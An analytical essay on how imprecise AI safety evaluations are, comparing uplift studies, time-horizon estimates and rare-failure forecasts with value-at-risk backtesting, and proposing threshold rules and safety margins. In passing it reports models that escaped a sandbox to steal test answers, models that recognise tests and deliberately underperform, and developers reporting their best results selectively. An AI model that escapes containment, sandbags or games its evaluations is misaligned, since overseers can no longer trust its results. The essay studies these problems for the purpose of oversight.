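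*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appeared in February 2026, reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with language models as well. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet.

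Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with the models and 5 of 76 without them. The estimate for the main outcome therefore depends on nine successes, much as a VaR estimate depends on the observations in the tail. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, though the usual formula is only approximate with so few successes. The models may have made participants much less likely to succeed, or nearly three times as likely.

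The models may have helped despite this result. If they had doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a study of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The result does count against very large effects, since the interval excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested treating as the level of concern. For novices using those models on those tasks, the study offers some reassurance to a company whose threshold was a fivefold uplift, but almost no information to one whose threshold was a doubling.

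The individual tasks gave the researchers somewhat more information, because many more people completed those than completed the whole sequence. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval, though narrower than the one for the whole sequence, still includes no benefit. The pooled result is also less directly relevant, because an attacker who can complete each step some of the time may still never complete them all.

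Smaller studies are much less precise. Suppose 15 people attempt a task with a model's help and 15 without it, and three succeed in the first group and one in the second. A report could accurately call this a threefold uplift, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 26, so the data are compatible with the model hindering people or making a rare skill common. A developer that wanted to clear its model could cite the lack of statistical significance, while a critic could cite the threefold increase.

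The models tested in such a study are no longer the latest by the time it is published. Between August 2025, when the laboratory work ended, and the end of February 2026, METR added time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, among others. Even if the study had ruled out a doubling for the models of mid-2025, a company deciding about Opus 4.6 would have had to argue that the result still applied. A larger study would have produced a narrower interval, but recruiting and supervising several times as many people would probably have delayed the result further.

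### What developers report

The laboratory study and METR's chart are unusual because readers can calculate or check their intervals. METR releases the outcome of each attempt, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to test its curve and ErnestScribbler to test its human times. METR's researchers also published the 40% drop for Opus 4.6, which made their headline figure look less reliable.

System cards, the documents in which AI companies describe the tests they ran on a new model, seldom give readers enough information to work out how precise a result is, as Kaur found when auditing developers' public documents. Readers need the number of trials as well as the percentage. If a model passed 40% of a set of tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61% for 20 tasks and from 36% to 44% for 500.

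The number of successes and the total number of attempts are not always enough to judge how precise an evaluation is. METR's data would look very precise to someone who knew only that a model had made more than a thousand attempts. Readers of a system card would also need the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and some indication of how similar the tasks are.

### Comparison with a 300-day VaR

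Danielsson and Zhou wrote only about finance, but their intervals are useful for comparison with AI evaluations. In the table below, 1 is the estimate, except in the simulation, where it is the true value. The last column gives the ratio of each interval's upper end to its lower end.

| Measurement | Data | Interval | Upper end / lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR, US stocks | 300 days | 0.65 to 1.49 | 2.3 |
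| 99% VaR, simulation with the heavier tail | 300 days | 0.61 to 2.46 | 4.0 |
| Time horizon, Opus 4.5 | about 170 tasks | 0.38 to 4.2 | 11 |
| Time horizon, Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks | 0.44 to 5.5 | 12 |
| Uplift in the laboratory study | 153 people | 0.28 to 3.6 | 13 |

The AI measurements are far less precise than the VaR estimates that Danielsson and Zhou considered nearly uninformative. The gap is larger than the table suggests, because the VaR intervals are at the 99% confidence level and the others are at 95%. At 95%, the upper end for US stocks would be about 1.9 times the lower end. METR's older intervals, which extended by a factor of two in each direction, were about as wide as the one from the simulation.

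The difference comes from how an error in a probability translates into an error in the quantity of interest. For VaR, the error is divided by the tail index, which shrinks it by more than two-thirds for an average US stock. For a time horizon, the error in the log-odds of success is divided by the slope of the curve, and a slope of 0.6 increases it by two-thirds. Sample size does not explain the difference, because METR has 31 long tasks, while a 99% VaR from 300 days depends on three observations.

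A relative error also has to be judged against the differences that matter. Time horizons have grown so much that an error of a factor of two can be harmless. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and even the lower limit for Opus 4.6 is 80 times as long. METR's evaluation shows clearly that the newer model is more capable, but it is not precise enough to determine whether that model's horizon is above or below a threshold of eight hours, or one of 40 hours.

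## Can rare failures be estimated from more common ones?

An evaluator who cannot run enough trials to see a rare failure can measure something more common and extrapolate. Danielsson and Zhou propose this approach for risk forecasts and call it probability shifting. They estimate expected shortfall at the 90% level, where tail observations are less scarce, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the 99% VaR.

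### The factor of 1.5

If losses follow a power law with tail index α, a loss that is ten times as rare is 10^(1/α) times as large. That takes VaR from the 90% level to the 99% level. In such a tail, VaR is also (α − 1)/α times the expected shortfall at the same level. Together these give

VaR(99%) ≈ 10^(1/α) × (α − 1)/α × ES(90%)

Most stocks have a tail index between 2.5 and 5. The factor that multiplies ES(90%) is 1.51 for an index of 2.5 and 1.27 for an index of 5. Danielsson and Zhou use 1.5, near the cautious end, for every portfolio because estimating the index each time would add more error. Starting from the 90% VaR would be riskier. The factor would range from 1.58 to 2.51, so a wrong guess about the tail would matter more.

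In their simulation with 300 days and a tail index of 2.5, shifting narrowed the interval for the 99% VaR from 0.61–2.46 times the true value to 0.63–1.65. The average estimate went from 11% too high to 7% too low. Nearly all of the improvement is at the top of the interval, so the method mainly protects banks from overestimating their risk. A bank could still report a VaR 37% below the true one. Even with ten years of data, the shifted estimate was 6% too low on average.

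The factor of 1.5 also works because the simulated losses do not follow a power law until well beyond the worst 10% of days, which the formula does not account for. With a tail index of 5, the formula gives 1.27, so multiplying by 1.5 should overshoot by 18%, but in the simulation it overshot by only 2%. A bank that knew its tail index was 5 and used the formula's factor of 1.27 would have understated its VaR by about 13%.

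### How a small error in the tail grows

Going from one day in ten to one in 100 is a short extrapolation, and safety questions usually need a longer one. Suppose a company runs an AI agent through 1,000 simulated jobs, and ten of them cause more than $1,000 of damage. The company wants to know how often the damage would exceed $100,000, which is 100 times as much. Under a power law with tail exponent α, that rate is 1% × 100^(−α).

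| Tail index | Predicted rate of damage above $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

Changing the index by 0.5 changes the answer tenfold, yet it is very hard to tell an index of 2 from one of 1.5 using the company's data. One job in 1,000 causes more than about $3,200 of damage if the index is 2, and more than $4,600 if it is 1.5. The usual estimate of the index from ten tail observations has a standard error of about 32%, which is larger than the gap between 2 and 1.5.

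Telling those two apart with a 5% chance of error each way would take about 130 jobs above $1,000, or 13,000 jobs in all. That is still far fewer than the 300,000 clean jobs needed to show directly that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But the smaller sample is enough only if the power law holds up to $100,000. The power law would fail if the agent never controlled more than $20,000, or if a rare kind of mistake cost far more than the ordinary ones.

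### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest AI counterpart to probability shifting. It tries to predict whether a model that behaves well on a few hundred test prompts will misbehave on at least one of the many thousands it receives in use.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on near misses. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply one time in 10,000. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then extend the line to a share of one in n to forecast the worst of n prompts. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest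 values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is straight.

For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any responses.

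The new method's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were below two percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with about two for most forecasts from 100 prompts.

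The method did fairly well on the direction of its errors, which matters for safety. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and three-quarters of them correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

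In all these tests, the "deployment" was at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, and its prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. Their fitted line also depends on only ten points, which is the number of days in the worst 1% when a 99% VaR is estimated from 1,000 days.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic that real users had sent to a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

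They trace the errors to three causes. Chance affects which scores end up in the test, and with ten points this tends to make the forecast too high. The true tail may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, an especially effective attack made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

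This probably explains why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. They generated all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions, so there were few kinds of prompt for a small test to miss. Real conversations are more varied. No forecasting method can solve this problem if a model's behaviour on common prompts says little about its behaviour on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose instead to train the model until the line fits. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge the danger of training a model against its own risk score. The model could learn to leak a secret later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would not detect it. When Schwarzer and Niekum checked, the trained models did not do this.

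In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the extrapolation by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain response, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs.

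Many requests have a low but nonzero probability of producing a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it measures the risk only for requests the evaluator already has. Even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For unseen requests, Angell and colleagues return to extreme value theory.

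### Splitting a task into milestones

Agent tasks allow another shortcut, because an agent that never finishes a task may still complete parts of it. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two such methods in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

The milestone method divides a task into steps, starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so it has a 1 in 400 chance of completing the whole task. In 100 full runs, an evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs at each step, the evaluator would see about five successes per step and could estimate the overall success rate with a typical error of about 65% of its true value.

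The other method measures how much help an agent needs. At each step the model suggests several actions, and an expert considers them from most to least probable and picks the first that would make progress. Picking the i-th suggestion multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. The milestone method's 97.5% interval did not contain the measured rate for one task when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, and for seven tasks when any run with the right final answer counted.

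All seven estimates were too low. Two of those misses were by less than two percentage points, which chance could explain in a rate measured from 100 runs, but others were large:

| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
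| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method counts only one route to the goal, but the agents found others. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order of steps, so they expect the resulting bias to be worse for open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

The expert-help estimates were too low for all ten tasks and bore little relation to the measured rates. The formula halves the estimate at every step, even if the expert accepts the model's first suggestion. Eight such steps give 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate for the doubling task. An agent that needs no help therefore gets an estimate near zero if the task is long enough.

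### What evaluators do now

Current evaluations mostly measure success directly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which evaluators run an agent several times on each task, compute a pass rate per task and average these rates. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, found that the model's average result on machine-learning research was below the human baseline, but that its best attempt beat the best expert solution in two cases.

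The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a looser way of testing parts of a dangerous task in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In these "bottleneck assessments", experts identify the capabilities that matter most and set the difficulty of the tests. Other evaluators use statistical models to learn more from small samples. *HiBayES* (2025) pools results across tasks using hierarchical Bayesian models, so the estimate for a task with few trials depends partly on how similar the evaluator assumes that task is to the others.

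Research on milestones now focuses on what can be concluded when every run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a task on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong's team had reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in one run. Forty failed runs of the whole task would support a limit of only about 1 in 11. The difference comes from assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones in order, and that it does no better in real use than from the starting points the evaluators prepared.

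An attacker can also try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, which can't be determined from the record. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 recorded failures cover at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they cover only ten.

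### Sampling error or model error

Each of these methods reduces sampling error by adding an assumption, and researchers have tested these assumptions mainly where they already knew the answer or could measure it directly. Danielsson and Zhou chose the loss distribution themselves, Jones and colleagues could generate all 100,000 prompts, and Højmark and colleagues used tasks with success rates of at least 3%. Checking an extrapolated failure rate of one in a billion would take enough trials to measure the rate directly, which would make the extrapolation unnecessary.

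A confidence interval around an extrapolated rate is usually calculated as if the assumption behind the extrapolation were true, so it can be narrow and wrong. The forecasts for toxic prompts, the milestone estimates and the expert-help estimates were also mostly or always too low, an error that makes models look safer than they are. A high extrapolated rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

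## Does Danielsson's argument hold for AI models?

Danielsson's recent writing on AI covers what happens when banks, traders and supervisors use it, and does not apply his argument to evaluations of AI models. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe one evaluation, a test of hacking skills at OpenAI in July 2026. During the test, two models escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Danielsson treats this as evidence of cyber risk and does not discuss how precise such tests are.

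Danielsson's work on AI returns to his older themes. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that financial crises occur once in 43 years and concludes that AI will learn little about them. The 2026 slides describe the rulebook for individual banks as an unusually good target for AI to optimise against, because it is public and fairly stable. In both arguments, AI studies the data or the rules and is not itself being measured. Applying the premises of his 2001 paper to AI evaluations therefore extends his reasoning, and he might not accept the results.

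Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closer to the question by asking which rules for managing banks' models would suit AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They find that independent testing and continuous monitoring partly carry over. But data on how often agents take harmful actions are scarce and soon out of date, and AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital.

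### Trials on demand

Imprecision is a smaller problem for many AI evaluations than for VaR. A bank gets one new observation per trading day, so a 1,000-day backtest takes four years. A company can ask a model 1,000 short questions in a day and continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

Markets also change while a bank collects its data, but a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same until the developer changes them. Two laboratories can test one model a year apart and combine their results, provided they have the same model, which isn't always certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and found no guarantee that the version in the public ranking was the one developers offered to customers.

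Many questions about capability concern common outcomes, which are easier to measure. A 99% VaR estimate uses only the few worst days in the sample, but an estimate of a success rate near 50% uses every result. With 300 independent tasks, the 95% interval for that success rate extends only about six percentage points either way. Common kinds of harmful output are also easy to measure, but rare ones are not.

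### Where data are still scarce

Writing good tasks and timing people on them is expensive. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon wrote for METR that, for this reason, the team did "the least work we could" to get a sufficiently robust result. Developers also train their models on the kinds of tasks that a program can score. To avoid overstating real-world performance, he argues, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training exercises. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people.

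Time for testing is also short. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. A new model also starts without a record. A bank can apply years of past price changes to a new portfolio of long-established shares, but a developer cannot treat the previous model's results as results for the new one.

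Evaluators are also measuring something less definite than a trading loss. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored the output, which attackers they assumed and how they sampled. For example, better scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking results without any change to the model. VaR forecasts also depend on the method, but the next day's profit or loss does not, so comparing the forecasts with actual results over time shows which method was more accurate.

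Clean results on test prompts also do not limit the harm in real use, unless there is reason to think that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Kaur gives a short proof of this. Suppose a model misbehaves only on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million test prompts but most of what attackers send. It has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 trials, and will then misbehave in most attacks. Daníelsson made a similar objection to using data from calm years, because traders behave differently in a crisis. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, with parameters chosen for illustration, attackers caused trouble in only 3% of an AI agent's sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

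The premise about imprecision therefore holds for rare failures, long agent tasks and uplift studies. It mostly fails for common behaviours that a program can score, although a precise score may still have been measured under the wrong conditions.

### The best of five evaluations

A bank can exploit the weakness of a backtest to report less risk than it has. AI developers have more freedom to do the same, because they usually run the evaluations themselves and can rerun them.

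The hypothetical company's test of 20 tasks wrongly clears a model with a true success rate of 60% about 13% of the time (12.75%, to be exact). If the company runs five such tests, each with new tasks, and reports the lowest score, the chance of clearing the model is

1 − (1 − 0.1275)^5 = 49%

A larger test with a lower error rate helps, but the same trick still works on it. The last column below uses the 266-task test, which wrongly clears such a model only 5% of the time.

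| Evaluations run, lowest score reported | False clearance, 20 tasks each | False clearance, 266 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 49% | 23% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% |
| 27 | 97% | 75% |

The extra data are not the problem. If the company pooled all five small tests and applied the 50% rule to the 100 results, it would clear the model less than 2% of the time. The same 100 trials can make the evaluation much better or much worse, depending on what the company reports. (Repeating the same 20 tasks would give it less to choose from, because a model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently.)

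A rule that requires only the result of a suitable evaluation does not forbid this, and staff can do it without intending to deceive anyone. They may improve a prompt, repair a task or switch to a later version of the model, then report the most recent score. If they look for faults in the test only when the score is above the threshold, the final score will tend to be too low, even if each repair is justified.

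Singh and colleagues examined data on two million comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and documented selective reporting on a large scale. An unstated policy let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues used simulations and submitted their own models to show that choosing the best version inflates the published score. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. On a test of 20 tasks, that is about 22 percentage points.

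As the researchers disclose, several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the study grew out of their complaint that the site showed users their model too rarely. The evidence also concerns a contest in which developers want high scores, while a safety threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. It shows that developers will select results when the rules allow it, but not that any developer has done so to stay below a threshold. Outsiders would struggle to find out, since they seldom know how many tests a company ran.

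*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main challenges and warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Danielsson describes the same behaviour in banking. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he and Uthemann write that AI is very good at finding strategies with the same economic outcome but a lower capital charge. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance", because the most damaging gaming stays within the law.

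The premise that firms will exploit a rule they know also applies to AI developers, probably more strongly. A bank has to build a special portfolio to lower its VaR without lowering its risk, whereas a developer only has to run another test.

### Tests that change what they measure

Daníelsson's corollary is that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it, because banks with similar limits sell together and their sales move the prices that the model was supposed to forecast. AI evaluations lack this mechanism. Testing a finished AI model does not change its weights, and a threshold in one company's policy does not make another company's model more dangerous.

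A rule can still change how developers train their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. They warn that such training can fit a model to the ranking without making it better in general. Safety training has the same weakness. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm behind them. A developer that trains its model on the wordings in a public test will get a better score, but attackers may still get harmful answers by rephrasing their requests.

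An AI model can also undermine the test, because it may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Nagaraj and Lee write that this has "no banking analogue". A bank's backtest does not change how the market behaves.

Models increasingly recognise tests. Developers have reported models saying during an evaluation that they seemed to be under test, and Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests they detect. Suppose a company repeats a test on a newer model, which attacks other systems less often than its predecessor did but says more often that it is being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer model is safer, that it is better at spotting tests, or both. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test, although recognising it does not show that the model will misbehave afterwards.

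Running more trials does not correct for a model that deliberately fails tests. Suppose a model would succeed at 60% of hacking tasks in real use, but recognises 40% of the test tasks as tests and fails them on purpose. Its expected score is 36%. With 2,000 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 38%, so the company can be very confident in a figure that is about 24 percentage points too low. Kaur describes a more extreme case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation. All the trials then reflect that one decision, so running more of them adds little information.

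So the corollary holds for AI evaluations too, but for different reasons and with more direct evidence. In experiments, training on prompts like those in a test has inflated the score, and evaluators have observed models recognising when they are being tested. It is less clear how much regulation itself worsens either problem, since developers already train for high rankings without it.

### No violations to count

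Daníelsson's last premise was that VaR measures ordinary bad days while regulators fear the collapse of the banking system. Capability evaluations are more closely tied to the event regulators fear. A model that cannot write a working exploit cannot carry out an attack that depends on writing one, whereas a bank with a low VaR can still fail. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe: that a model which does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before dangerous capabilities develop. Both premises may fail if evaluators elicit the model's capabilities poorly or the model deliberately underperforms.

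Checking whether an evaluation was right is much harder than checking a VaR forecast. A bank can compare its forecasts with about 250 outcomes a year, and counting violations, as the weak traffic light test does, is enough to identify a very bad risk model. A company that releases an AI model after an evaluation is in effect forecasting that the model will not help anyone cause a disaster. If no disaster follows, the forecast may have been right or the company may have been lucky.

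The history of AI is too short to show how often catastrophes happen. ChatGPT appeared four years ago. If there has been no catastrophe since, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4 per year, or one every 16 months. Even that weak limit holds only if today's models are no more dangerous than those of 2022. Danielsson considers one financial crisis in 43 years too few to learn from, and AI may not have had any catastrophes.

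Smaller incidents could provide a fuller record if companies reported them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes gaps in reporting. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may partly explain the gaps.

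Even with complete incident reporting, regulators could not backtest AI evaluations. A 99% VaR implies two or three violations a year, so ten are evidence against the model. A finding that an AI model solves 40% of hacking tasks does not imply any particular number of incidents, so incident counts cannot contradict it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for turning evaluation results, uplift studies and incident reports into estimates of risk, and applies it to cyberattacks. With such estimates, regulators could compare predicted and actual numbers of common attacks. They could not check estimates for catastrophes this way, because there would be no events to count.

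### Does imprecision disqualify a threshold rule?

Opponents of threshold rules can accept that AI companies have more data than banks and still argue that the extra data help least in the cases where a rule matters most, namely models close to the threshold and harms so rare that no feasible number of trials is enough. The developer also controls the elicitation, the number of attempts and the report. When a bank's model is wrong, violations accumulate and the supervisor can act, but a bad rule for AI could go unnoticed until the disaster it was meant to prevent. Banks also hold capital against their mistakes, whereas Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing comparable exists for irreversible harm, since a reserve cannot bring back stolen data. On this view, a pass mainly gives people unjustified confidence, and a cruder rule would be safer.

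The nearest counterpart to Daníelsson's crude capital ratio is a threshold on training compute, which developers can calculate with no sampling error. But a capital ratio protects a bank directly, because the capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, while a compute threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, which may include running evaluations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a first filter for choosing which models to evaluate, but not as the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. A crude rule would replace evaluations only if it required the same safeguards, such as protection against theft, for every model above the threshold. Developers of harmless large models would then pay for unnecessary safeguards, and dangerous small models would be exempt.

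Defenders of threshold rules reply that regulators should keep such rules but write them to account for imprecision. Kaur compares AI evaluation with medicine, where regulators once approved drugs after small trials in which nobody had suffered harm, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators kept trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make. An AI evaluator can likewise calculate the sampling error before the test begins, and can often reduce it by paying for more trials.

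Dropping the threshold would not remove the uncertainty either, because someone would still have to decide whether to release the model, using the same evaluation results and with more discretion. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for evidence-based policy served to play down known dangers. Their argument supports acting under uncertainty in general, so it supports a compute threshold as much as a capability threshold.

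The defenders have the better case on sampling error, since its size is known and companies can often afford to reduce it. Their reply is much weaker on selective reporting, poor elicitation and models that recognise tests, because a larger sample does not correct these errors. But when scores above a threshold trigger safeguards, these errors mostly push scores down. Unless the model has memorised the answers, a score above the threshold is therefore more trustworthy than one below it, so evaluations give stronger grounds for requiring safeguards than for waiving them.

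## How can a rule allow for imprecise measurement?

Because high scores are more trustworthy than low ones, a rule can treat them differently. Suppose the hypothetical company now has 100 independent tasks, gives its model one trial on each, and regards a true success rate of 50% or more as dangerous. It still has to decide which scores should trigger safeguards.

### Four decision rules

The simplest rule uses the point estimate, so the company adds safeguards if the model passes 50 tasks or more.

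A stricter rule uses the upper confidence bound. The company adds safeguards unless it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%, which requires 41 passes or fewer. A more lenient rule uses the lower bound. The company adds safeguards only if it can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 50%, which requires 59 passes or more.

The fourth rule has three zones. The company clears a model if it passes 41 tasks or fewer, adds safeguards if it passes 59 or more, and runs 300 further tasks if the score is in between. It then applies the upper-bound rule to all 400 results, so it clears the model at 183 passes or fewer.

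The binomial formula gives the chance that the company adds safeguards under each rule.

| Rule | True rate 40% | True rate 50% | True rate 60% | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3% | 54% | 98% | 100 |
| Unless upper bound is below 50% | 38% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| Only if lower bound is above 50% | 0.01% | 4% | 62% | 100 |
| Three zones | under 1% | 92% | over 99.9% | 213 to 373 |

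The first column shows false alarms. In the other two columns, the remainder up to 100% is the rate of false clearance.

The choice of bound determines who has the burden of proof. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer has to show that its model is below the danger level, while under the lower-bound rule, whoever wants safeguards has to show that the model is above it. A score of 50 out of 100 is not enough to show either, so the developer adds safeguards only under the upper-bound rule.

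The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a small sample. Under the upper-bound rule, a model with a true rate of 40% would trigger safeguards 87% of the time with 20 tasks, 38% with 100 and 5% with 266, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to run more tasks. Under the lower-bound rule, a model with a true rate of 60% would trigger them 13% of the time with 20 tasks and 95% with 266, so a developer that wanted to avoid safeguards would run as few tasks as possible.

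The best rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If models at 40% and 60% are equally common, the upper-bound rule is better than the point estimate once a false clearance is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower-bound rule is better than the point estimate only if a false alarm is more than about 13 times as bad as a false clearance. Giving false alarms that much weight would be strange for a dangerous capability, though it may suit a rule that imposes a heavy penalty on the developer.

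Raman and colleagues accept either of the first two approaches for uplift. A developer may compare either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they want evaluators to do more work with a larger sample, as in the three-zone rule.

Three zones give the best results in the table, but a model at 50% needs 373 tasks on average because it lands in the middle zone 91% of the time. It also gets two chances to be cleared, which raises its rate of false clearance to about 8%, although each bound has a 5% error rate. Using 97.5% bounds in both rounds would keep the total below 5%. The rule must also specify what happens during the extra testing. If developers can release the model in the meantime, they benefit from testing slowly.

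### How large should a safety margin be?

The upper-bound rule already contains a safety margin. The danger level is 50% but safeguards start at 42%, so the margin is eight percentage points. For a danger level of 50% and N independent tasks, the margin that limits false clearance to 5% is approximately

margin ≈ 1.645 × √(0.25 / N) = 0.82 / √N

The exact margin is 20 points with 20 tasks, eight with 100 and four with 400. Limiting false clearance to 1% with 100 tasks requires a margin of 12 points. A fixed margin of eight points would be too small for a developer with 20 tasks and needlessly strict for one with 1,000. The EU Code of Practice leaves the size of the margin to each company. It could instead require at least the margin this formula gives for the company's effective sample size.

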